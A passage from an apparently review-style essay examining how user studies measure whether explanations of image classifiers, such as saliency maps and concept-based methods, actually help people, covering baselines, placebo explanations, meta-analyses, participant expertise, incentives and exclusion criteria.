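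The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers looked for a reason after the maps had failed, and they did not vary similarity while keeping everything else the same. The fox task differed from the others in other ways too. For example, its classifier was a different network from the one used for the huskies and wolves, and its errors may not have followed any rule that 15 examples could convey. The claim about why one task failed and two did not is effectively based on only three data points.

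Comparisons within each task give mixed results. In the husky and wolf task, ranking the six methods by similarity reverses their ranking by usefulness, apart from a tie. But the similarity score depends on which regions a map marks. A map that clearly marks the snow and grass, which are the right regions, will get a low score for that reason alone. The result may therefore show that accurate maps are more useful, which could be true even if nothing were missing from the maps.

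Integrated Gradients significantly helped people on the leaves, even though its similarity score there, 0.411, was slightly higher than any method's score on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that above some level of similarity, maps may stop being useful however good they are, but these scores do not show where that level would be, if it exists.

A better test is to add the missing information and see whether people can then predict the classifier's output for the foxes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) did this with a concept-based explanation, which shows the visual patterns that a network has learned to recognise. All four researchers behind the original experiment also worked on *CRAFT*.

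CRAFT cuts up images that a network assigned to one class and records how the network's internal units respond to each piece. It then breaks these responses into a small number of recurring patterns, or concepts, and varies the strength of each one to measure how much the output changes. People see the image pieces that best represent the most influential concepts, along with a heatmap of where each concept appears. In one example, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed only which parts of the picture influenced the label, while CRAFT indicated that the network had responded to patterns resembling dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people shovelling.

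CRAFT scored 1.53 on the huskies and wolves, 1.15 on the leaves and 0.87 on the foxes. Adding "what" to "where" helped most on the huskies and wolves, where saliency maps already worked well. On the leaves, CRAFT barely improved on the best saliency maps, which scored 1.13. On the foxes, where the hypothesis predicts that people most need the "what", they did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

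This weakens the hypothesis without refuting it. CRAFT may have shown the wrong "what", since a picture of a kit fox's ear does little to help someone who cannot see how it differs from a red fox's ear. The problem may also lie in the network. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that covers this work, Fel (2024) considers two possible reasons why saliency maps fail in complex cases. The maps may reveal too little, or the networks may need to be brought closer to human reasoning. If a network relies on features that people do not recognise, showing those features may not help either.

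### A 2025 repeat with different results

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the procedure with 465 new participants, comparing their own concept-based method with CRAFT and an older method, ACE. VisionLogic finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's output. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, which indicates which part the feature responds to. Geng and colleagues used 5, 10 and 15 training images in the three rounds. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers.

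| Method and study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves (2022) or otters and beavers (2025) | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2022 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, 2022 | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ACE, 2025 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT, 2025 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic, 2025 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than giving no explanation only on the huskies and wolves (p = 0.03). On the otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than giving no explanation (p = 0.16). Again, none of the methods helped with the foxes.

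That last result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because people in the repeat evidently needed much less help. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 84% to 89% of the fox outputs, compared with 59% to 62% in the original experiment, even though the instructions and the species were the same. As a result, no explanation could have scored much above 1.17.

CRAFT's score on the huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 to 0.89, although the method and the type of task had not changed. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues, to make the comparison fair, presented all three methods as boxes drawn on the image, which may have removed some of what CRAFT conveys through its example pieces. The images and participants were also new. The 2022 comparison is weakened by Fel and colleagues' reuse of the original experiment's scores for people without explanations, instead of testing a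 new group alongside CRAFT. In both studies, the best concept-based method was the researchers' own. A Utility score therefore applies to one method in one set-up and may not carry over to another study, even when the task has the same name.

### What other tasks require

Müller's review looks for the same kind of mismatch across many more experiments. Grouping studies by task did not explain the results, because studies that asked people to predict the AI's output variously found benefits, null results and harm. Müller therefore also grouped them by cognitive requirement, meaning what people had to find out to succeed.

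Explanations helped most consistently when the task was to detect a bias or bug, but even then the benefit depended on the type of bug. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), people judged whether a classifier was good enough to sell. Saliency maps made their judgements more realistic when the classifier relied on a misleading cue in the images, because a map can mark where the cue is. The maps did not have this effect when the training data contained wrong labels, which have no location in the image, or when some of the classifier's internal weights had been reset.

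Müller found no benefit in any of the three studies in which people had to understand why a classifier confused similar classes. Two of these, the original fox experiment and the CRAFT study, report the same figures for saliency maps, so they count as one piece of evidence. In the third, Shen and Huang (2020) found that maps made people worse at guessing which wrong label a classifier had chosen. This happened when the classifier had confused things that look alike, which fits the account by Colin and colleagues, but also when the background had misled the classifier, the kind of error that maps should reveal.

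The same reasoning applies when people have to judge the image instead of the classifier. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the age of faces, and saliency maps did not help. Müller's explanation is that people already know where to look on a face but have difficulty turning wrinkles into a number of years, and a map has no information about that. By contrast, one type of map helped experienced chess players choose a move, perhaps because finding the important squares is a large part of the problem.

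Müller advises researchers to check before a study whether highlighting parts of an image could plausibly help with the task. This is sensible, but a good match between explanation and task does not guarantee a benefit. Results were inconsistent even when people had to work out which image features affected a classifier's performance, which is close to what the highlighting is designed to show. Müller also chose the groupings after seeing that simpler ones did not explain the results, so they need testing in new experiments. The most direct test would give people tasks that look the same but require different knowledge, while keeping the images and the classifier as similar as possible.

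Researchers can also change the explanation to suit the question. An ordinary saliency map for a kit fox marks what counted towards "kit fox", and much of that might count towards "red fox" too. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes evaluating maps that answer contrastive questions, such as why the model chose "sports car" rather than "convertible". Such a map could narrow the search to the places where the two classes differ, but it wouldn't show what the difference is. The paper's metrics measure how faithful these maps are, which poorly predicts whether they would help people tell the foxes apart.

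### What people already know

An explanation can contain the right information and still make no difference because people already have it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to estimate this. A program produces the explanation from the input and the model's output, so a perfect reasoner who had both would learn nothing new from it. Real people miss things, and the explanation can help only if it supplies some of what they miss. To estimate how much it could supply, researchers first collect people's decisions without the explanation and then calculate:

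added information = best possible accuracy using those decisions and the explanation − best possible accuracy using those decisions alone

In one of the two earlier experiments that the paper reanalyses, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The added information was close to zero for nearly all the explanations, presumably because people can usually tell whether a review is positive by reading it. The explanations changed average accuracy by at most two percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this null result by calculating the added information first, which requires only a pilot group working without explanations.

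In the other experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly on their own. The explanations did contain information that people lacked, and heatmaps marking the important words raised accuracy by ten points. But heatmaps marking random words raised it by seven. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with the explanations' content.

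## Choosing what the explanation is compared with

The measured benefit of an explanation is a difference between two conditions, so it depends on the baseline as well as on the explanation. If the hotel-review experiment had not included a group that saw random heatmaps, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt that the content of the real heatmaps produced the whole ten-point gain.

### One experiment, four results

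The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter. In the decision task, 18 people judged the fat content of the plates without AI and were correct 46% of the time. The 19 who saw the AI's recommendation were correct 68% of the time, and the 65 who saw the recommendation with explanations were correct 74% of the time. The table compares the 74% with four baselines.

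| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | +24 points | Whether people with this display do better than chance |
| Person without AI | 46% | +28 points | The recommendation and the explanation together |
| Person with the recommendation (AI-only condition) | 68% | +6 points | The explanation |
| AI without a person | 75% | −1 point | Whether involving a person improves on the AI |

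A paper could truthfully report any of these differences as its main result, but only the six-point difference measures what the explanations added. The recommendation accounted for 22 of the 28 points between people with explained recommendations and people without AI.

The six-point difference is also less certain than it looks. Buçinca and colleagues report it as significant (p = 0.02), but their statistics imply that they treated all 2,016 answers as independent. Each person gave 24 answers, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the 19 people in the AI-only condition provided less information than the same number of independent answers would have.

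The other baselines can be useful for different questions. A hospital considering a system may only want to know whether its doctors do better with the whole system than without it. Comparing people who use the AI with the AI alone shows whether adding a person improves the decisions. In the food experiment, anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 75% of the plates, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had never questioned the AI. This comparison matters less if a person has to make the decision anyway, for example because the law requires it.

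In the saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed, people with maps usually did no better than the AI alone, or the results were mixed. In a few studies they did better, but groups with no maps or deliberately uninformative ones showed similar improvements.

### A missing AI-only condition

Some studies test the recommendation and the explanation only together. A well-known example is *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018). Five anaesthesiologists used data recorded during past operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood. They worked either unaided or with a model's prediction and an explanation of it.

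Amarasinghe and colleagues accept the study as compelling evidence that the system could improve doctors' decisions, but they point out that no condition showed the prediction without the explanation. The study therefore provides no evidence of what the explanation added, and the prediction may have produced the whole improvement. If Buçinca and colleagues had left out the same condition, they would have measured a difference of 28 points instead of six.

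Later researchers have still credited the explanations. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues list the anaesthesia study among earlier studies that found attribution methods helped people make more accurate decisions.

### Comparing people with guessing

Researchers sometimes use guessing as the baseline because their task allows no other. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In the main task, people saw a photograph and four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers removed the class names so that people could not answer from what they already knew about birds or everyday objects.

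Without the class names, a group that got no explanations would have had no way to tell the four options apart, so Kim and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. With GradCAM saliency maps, people picked the correct bird prediction 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right. This 46-point gain over guessing shows that the maps contained some information about which option was correct. The maps would not necessarily add 46 points in normal use, where people would also see the class name and perhaps a confidence score.

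Even that information was mostly missing when the classifier was wrong, which is when people needed it. In those cases, people who saw GradCAM maps of the birds picked the correct option 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On ImageNet, they scored 51.2% when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that none of the four explanation methods they tested was reliably useful yet. But a reader who saw only that people beat chance when the classifier was right could easily conclude that the maps worked.

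In a second task, people saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With GradCAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If both kinds of prediction count equally, their accuracy was 52.6%.

Kim and colleagues say the explanations made people this ready to agree, by creating trust even in wrong predictions. Their study can't establish this, because nobody judged the predictions without explanations. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people accepted most labels even without an explanation. Those who saw only a confidence score accepted about 67% of the labels on unaltered dog pictures, compared with 63% to 73% for those who saw explanations, depending on the type.

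### Five displays and a confidence score

Nguyen and colleagues tested 320 lay participants and included most of the comparisons that other studies leave out. Each of the five displays had 30 to 35 participants on ImageNet and another 30 to 35 on the dog images. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score, including the group without an explanation. This baseline is harder to beat than a label alone, because the score already indicates how likely the label is to be wrong.

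One group saw saliency maps of the classifier made with GradCAM, and another saw maps made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's score for the label. A third group saw placebo maps, in which a separate program marked the most eye-catching object in the picture. The fourth saw the picture's three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class that are most similar to it in the classifier's internal features.

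The table gives the percentage of labels that people judged correctly. The columns for all images include those the researchers altered to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, easy | Dogs, all | Dogs, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 87.5 | 60.6 | 76.7 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 91.8 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
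| Placebo map | 72.1 | 89.3 | 61.7 | 77.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 92.7 | 57.2 | 78.4 |

The easy images were unaltered pictures whose labels were either correct with a confidence score of at least 80% or wrong with a score below 30%. A person who accepted labels with a score above 50% and rejected the rest would have judged every easy image correctly, but people who saw only the score judged 85.4% of them correctly on ImageNet.

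All four additions improved people's scores on the easy ImageNet pictures. The placebo map added 3.9 points and GradCAM added 2.1, so a small gain is not good evidence that people learned something about the classifier. Each group gave only about 200 answers on these pictures, so chance could explain differences of this size.

Across all ImageNet pictures, nearest neighbours were significantly better than GradCAM and the placebo map, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone. Without the group that saw only the score, nearest neighbours would have looked like the best option. Comparisons between explanations can also be unfair. Müller found that saliency maps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation, but notes that researchers often design such studies to showcase a new method.

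On the dogs, which lay people know less about, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation and with nearest neighbours than with either the confidence score alone or the placebo map. However, most of the labels in this test were wrong, unlike in normal use. In the estimate for unaltered pictures, weighted to match normal use, people with nearest neighbours did best on the dogs, at 82.9%, compared with 76.5% for people with only the score.

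The reversal occurs because people who saw neighbours agreed with the classifier more often. On unaltered dog pictures, they accepted 73% of its labels, compared with 67% for people who saw only the score. They were therefore right more often about correct labels (79.6% against 75.1%) and less often about wrong ones (33.0% against 41.7%). Agreeing more often raises accuracy when most labels are right, as in ordinary use, but lowers it when most are wrong.

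The weighted estimate can also be compared with the accuracy of the classifier working alone. For this baseline, a program accepted each label whose confidence score was above a fixed threshold and rejected the others. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy. The program judged 81.1% of the dog labels correctly, and only the group shown nearest neighbours did better.

On ImageNet, the program scored 80.8%, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with the best heatmap 88.8%. People therefore had half of the eight-point advantage over the program without any heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues report that people with any of the three kinds of heatmap, including the placebo, scored roughly six to eight points higher than the program. People with the placebo must then have scored about two points higher than people with only the confidence score, which leaves about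 two points for whatever the real maps revealed about the classifier.

Müller lists other experiments in which adding saliency maps to confidence scores helped, made no difference or did harm. In one medical study, maps alone did not improve diagnosis, but maps shown with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. These results alone do not show whether the maps contributed to the improvement.

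### What a placebo controls for

Besides conveying information about the model, an explanation can make people spend longer on a case, look more closely at one part of a picture, or think the AI is competent. A placebo explanation should have the same side effects but contain no information about the model. The difference between the placebo and the AI-only condition then measures the effect of showing something that looks like an explanation, and the difference between the real explanation and the placebo measures the effect of the real explanation's content.

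A good placebo is hard to make. If people see through it, as the fraud analysts apparently did with lists of random or irrelevant inputs, it no longer has the same side effects as a real explanation. A placebo can also contain information by accident. Both Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues used maps of the most eye-catching object, which is often what the classifier relied on. The comparison then underestimates the value of the real map's content.

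*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared informative explanations with placebos and with no explanation in an experiment on learning chess. Online participants practised two tactics, the fork and the pin, on up to ten puzzles. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When participants chose a wrong move, a computer assistant recommended the best one.

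The first group got only the recommendation. The second group also got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which added no information because they already knew the assistant recommended the best move. The third group got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then had up to five test puzzles to solve without the assistant.

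| | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test before exclusions | 29 | 31 | 37 |
| People in the test after exclusions | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The score was higher when people solved a puzzle faster and in fewer moves. In the test, people who had been given actionable explanations scored significantly higher than those given placebos (p = 0.02), but not significantly higher than those given no explanation. The placebo group had the lowest average, so the placebos may have hurt performance and caused part of the gap between those two groups. If the experiment had compared actionable explanations only with placebos, it would have looked like a clear success for informative explanations.

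During practice, the placebo group had scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.02). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebos gave people confidence in the assistant and in themselves without teaching them anything they could use later. Because a placebo may itself affect performance, researchers also need an AI-only condition.

The exclusions also weaken the result. The researchers dropped test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of 371 attempts, or 44%. Since the explanations could have affected how many attempts were dropped, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

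Shymanski and colleagues expected any coherent explanation, even a placebo, to satisfy people more than no explanation. Satisfaction scores on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers took the lack of a difference between placebo and actionable explanations as support for their view that an explanation's quality does not affect satisfaction. But the study had about 30 people per group and no test for equivalence, so its data can't show that quality has no effect.

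In the food experiment, by contrast, people rated the AI as more helpful when it gave explanations (3.78 out of 5, versus 3.26 without them). Buçinca and colleagues had no placebo group, so they could not tell whether the content of the explanations or their mere presence raised the ratings.

### How often studies have the right comparison

Many studies lack these conditions. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies and found that most lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. A larger share of the studies in Müller's sample had a baseline, with 47 of 68 saliency-map studies comparing the maps with no explanation, but Müller had already excluded studies without a control condition.

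Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, searched for experiments to include in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. The search found 235 reports of experiments that measured people's performance and involved a relevant type of explanation. Haag discarded 82 of them (35%) because they had no control group working either unaided or with the AI's output alone.

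### What the combined results show

After further exclusions, Haag's meta-analysis covered 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them tested people on decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Haag left out forward simulation studies, experiments in which people saw explanations only after the task, and designs in which the same person worked under several kinds of support.

Haag measured each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation between participants. AI recommendations with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with AI recommendations alone (0.01 to 0.16, p = 0.02). If participants varied as much as they did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 0.52 would be roughly four to six percentage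 points of accuracy and 0.09 would be one point at most.

The two averages come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact contribution of the recommendation. Some of the AI-only groups also saw a confidence score. Even so, the pattern matches the food experiment, in which most of the improvement came from the recommendation.

A small average could result from large benefits in some studies and large harms in others, but there is only limited evidence of this. Five of the 68 comparisons with AI-only support were outliers. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the results varied only slightly more than they would by chance. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the results.

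Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment, excluding participants after assignment and selective reporting. In the comparison with AI-only support, the average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. All but the low-risk average were significant. This suggests that flawed methods inflate the apparent benefit of explanations, although the high-risk figure rests on only nine comparisons. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no support, where low-risk studies had a larger average effect than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference was not significant.

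An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found that AI recommendations with explanations helped people compared with no support. Its estimate of the benefit of adding explanations to AI recommendations was about as small as Haag's, but not significant. The two papers differ mainly in the amount of data, though the difference in significance could make them appear to disagree about whether explanations help. They are not fully independent, because they share some studies and Haag reused some of the earlier paper's summary statistics.

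When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The confidence interval was −0.01 to 0.15, so the average benefit over AI-only support is probably small at best, whether or not it is statistically significant.

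## Who takes part and how much effort they make

A study measures how much an explanation helps the people who took part, and most of those people are paid online workers. At least 61.8% of the 68 saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed tested laypeople, mostly workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Another 16.2% did not describe their participants, who were presumably laypeople too. Domain experts took part in six studies (8.8%) and AI experts in four (5.9%). Only one of the 68 studies tested whether domain expertise changed the effect of the maps.

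It is hard to predict whether experts would benefit more or less, partly because "expert" can mean several things. Domain expertise, or knowledge of a subject such as X-rays or fraud, can shrink the measured benefit, because someone who already knows where to look gains nothing from a map that marks the place. It can also increase the benefit, because an expert may understand why the marked place matters. A dog breeder might see at once how a highlighted ear helps identify the breed, while a layperson would not.

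Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work. It should help people avoid misreading a heatmap, but it may also make them distrust one. Doctors and engineers can both lack familiarity with the format, meaning practice in reading a particular display. Practice makes an explanation quicker to use, unless people learn that the explanation is not worth reading, as one of the three fraud analysts apparently did.

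### Experts in the subject

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the cases also had arrows on the image pointing to the problem. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

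*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes this as a finding that less experienced clinicians benefited most. The non-radiologists lacked specialist training, but they had slightly more years of experience on average (10.8 against 9.5). The evidence that the two groups' gains differ is also weak, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not establish a difference. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for the 2.3-point gap between the gains, so chance could easily have produced it.

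The radiologists also had less room to improve. When they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other doctors. The arrows seemed to help the radiologists much more on the hardest case than overall.

The advice in this study was always correct, so the arrows could have raised accuracy merely by making doctors more willing to agree. If some of the advice had been wrong, the non-radiologists might have lost what they gained. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reviews research in which novice clinicians tended to follow incorrect advice even when they said they were sceptical.

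It is also unclear how far the result applies to explanations from an AI. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, and the researchers told about half of the doctors that the advice came from a human colleague. Their statistical model implies that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for doctors who thought the advice came from a colleague, but by only 1.3 for those who thought it came from an AI. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.14).

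Only one study in Müller's review tested domain expertise. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists different styles of saliency map for diagnosing bone fractures. The more expert radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The less expert did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red or blue to show whether a fracture was present. These results only compare one map with another, but they suggest that a study with a single style of map could miss a benefit for some participants.

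Comparing experts with laypeople is harder when each group takes part in a separate study. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared the two groups this way for predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen. Participants chose a place on a map to send a patrol, saw an AI's choice, and then made a final decision. The AI's choice came with a text explanation, a visual one, both, or neither.

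The experts were 12 retired Dutch police officers, an average of three for each version of the display. The lay sample had 180 online participants, 45 for each version. The officers were 65 to 70 years old and did the study in Dutch. The laypeople all did it in English, and about three-quarters of them were under 35. Any difference between the two groups' results could therefore come from age, language or recruitment as well as from police experience.

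None of the explanations helped either group follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust in the AI than the other officers (61 versus 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but lay participants showed no such difference. Each version had about three officers, so one or two unusually trusting people could account for the higher figure.

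The task also gave the officers little chance to use their expertise. Everyone read investigation notes that the researchers had written, partly to give both groups the same knowledge. The researchers also assigned the right answers, so police experience could not have helped much in finding them. They decided in advance which four of the eight rounds the AI would get wrong. On average, the officers chose the right place in four rounds and the laypeople in three.

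### Experts in machine learning

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five of them used GradCAM maps and judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, while six used nearest neighbours and judged 76.7% correctly. Lay participants had scored 72.6% with GradCAM maps and 76.1% with nearest neighbours.

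Müller cites this as evidence that AI experts benefit no more from saliency maps than laypeople do. The experiment cannot show that, because no expert worked with the confidence score alone. The five GradCAM scores also varied so much (a standard deviation of 8.7 points) that their average could easily be off by four points. The researchers chose each group for its familiarity with the method it would use, so the gap between the groups may reflect differences between the people as well as between the explanations.

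Technical knowledge did make a difference in tasks about the model itself. Müller reports that in a study by Balayn and colleagues (2022), AI experts relied on saliency maps more than less experienced participants did when looking for bugs in a classifier. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Zöller and colleagues (2023) in which 36 people with varied expertise used explanations of a system that builds models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better.

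Experts may also judge explanations more harshly than novices. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten machine-learning experts try the explanations in a tool for building models without programming. The novices tended to rate the explanations higher (p = 0.082), while the experts were more critical of how detailed and complete they were. The study had no group without explanations.

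People's experience with AI tools may affect a study's results even if they know nothing about how the tools work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested AI advice rather than explanations. The advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among 78 who had. When the system withheld some of its predictions, those who had used such a tool regained all 9 points and the others only 3. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies in which people use an AI adviser for the first time.

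### When checking is worth the effort

Whatever people know, they still have to decide whether to read the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats this as weighing effort against benefit. People can accept the AI's answer without any effort, but it is sometimes wrong, and checking it is worthwhile only if the expected gain from catching errors outweighs the effort.

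On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. The explanations in many experiments don't do this. For example, reading an AI's written argument about a passage can take about as much work as reading the passage and answering the question. People then have no more reason to check than before, and the study finds no benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

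The table shows how much less often people accepted wrong suggestions under the first condition named than under the second. A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.

| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
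| Highlighted path or no explanation, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or no explanation, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted or written path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted or written path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of $0.50 or $0.01 per maze, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If the numbers are log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it. A study with only the easy or medium mazes would have reported a null result for the same explanation. However, the intervals for the three difficulty levels overlap, so the evidence that the explanation helps in hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that its benefit grows with difficulty.

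The written explanation gave the same information as the highlighted path, but as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). People had to trace the path through the maze themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-path group after the others, so the groups may have differed slightly. When 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error very easy to see, none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

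In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with the explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. This supports the idea that people value an explanation for the work it saves them.

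The account explains null results best when people could use the explanation to check the answer if they made the effort. A path through a maze lets them check it completely, but a saliency map usually does not. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect, unlike real ones, and that highlighting parts of an image gives incomplete information about a model. More effort cannot make up for missing information, and missing information may have been the problem with the fox maps.

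### Pay and practice

The bonus experiment varied how much people gained by checking the AI's suggestions. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of the mazes, so checking every suggestion perfectly would have earned people about a quarter of a cent more per maze at the low bonus and 12.5 cents more at the high one. The 114 participants relied on wrong suggestions less when the bonus was high. But the high bonus may have made people more careful with or without an explanation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report whether it made the explanation more useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better pay would turn null results into benefits.

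Many studies offer no reward for accuracy. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 that described the payment, 41 mentioned only a flat sum, and researchers usually did not explain how they had chosen the amount. A worker who plays a judge or a doctor risks only a few cents, and Kaur and colleagues point out that money can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive.

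Professionals have more at stake, but they may also have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. An online worker with a generous bonus might read an explanation more carefully than those clinicians would. Minor details of the display can also affect effort. In pilot studies for the maze experiments, results changed with the presence of a progress bar, the number of questions and whether the AI had a name.

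Participants also get little practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave people five practice questions, and the policing study had one trial round. *CoAX* had a longer training phase, with ten practice examples in each of two sessions. Its 335 online participants predicted a model's output from five facts about an item such as a wine. In each practice example, people in the explanation groups first predicted the output without the explanation, then with it, and then saw the right answer. The study paid £9 for about 35 minutes.

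People who had practised with explanations generally predicted the model's outputs better than people who had never seen one, even when the test included no explanations. The details varied between the three datasets. This shows that online workers can learn from explanations under favourable conditions, but not which of those conditions mattered.

### Comprehension checks and exclusions

This experiment included only the 335 people who passed a comprehension check after a tutorial. The researchers excluded the other 165, keeping 67% of those they screened. They describe this as comparable to earlier studies, which kept 71% and 76%.

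Removing people who misunderstand the display makes a benefit easier to detect, because their answers mostly add noise. But the result then applies to people who understood the display after a short tutorial, and a company that gives it to all its staff will have some who don't understand it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by nine points among people who pass a comprehension check and does nothing for the rest. If 67% pass, the average benefit across everyone is about six points.

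Passing the check did not guarantee that people used the explanation. Of the remaining participants, 14.2% gave answers that best fitted random guessing. This share was almost the same in both sessions, so there was no sign that people gave up as the study went on. One type of explanation showed how important each fact was, but not which output it favoured. In 22% to 35% of sessions with this explanation, depending on the dataset, people's answers best matched a strategy that ignored it.

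A very strict check can also remove competent people. In the ImageNet experiment, Nguyen and colleagues excluded lay participants who missed even one of ten control questions. The experts' reported average scores imply that two of the 11 missed one question each, but the researchers kept both experts.

Excluding participants who fail a check can bias the comparison if the check differs between groups. If only the explanation group has to answer questions about the explanation, that group loses more of its weaker members than the AI-only group does. It may then do better even if the explanation is useless. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same check before assigning them to groups.

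## Shortcuts around the explanation and explanations that give away the answer

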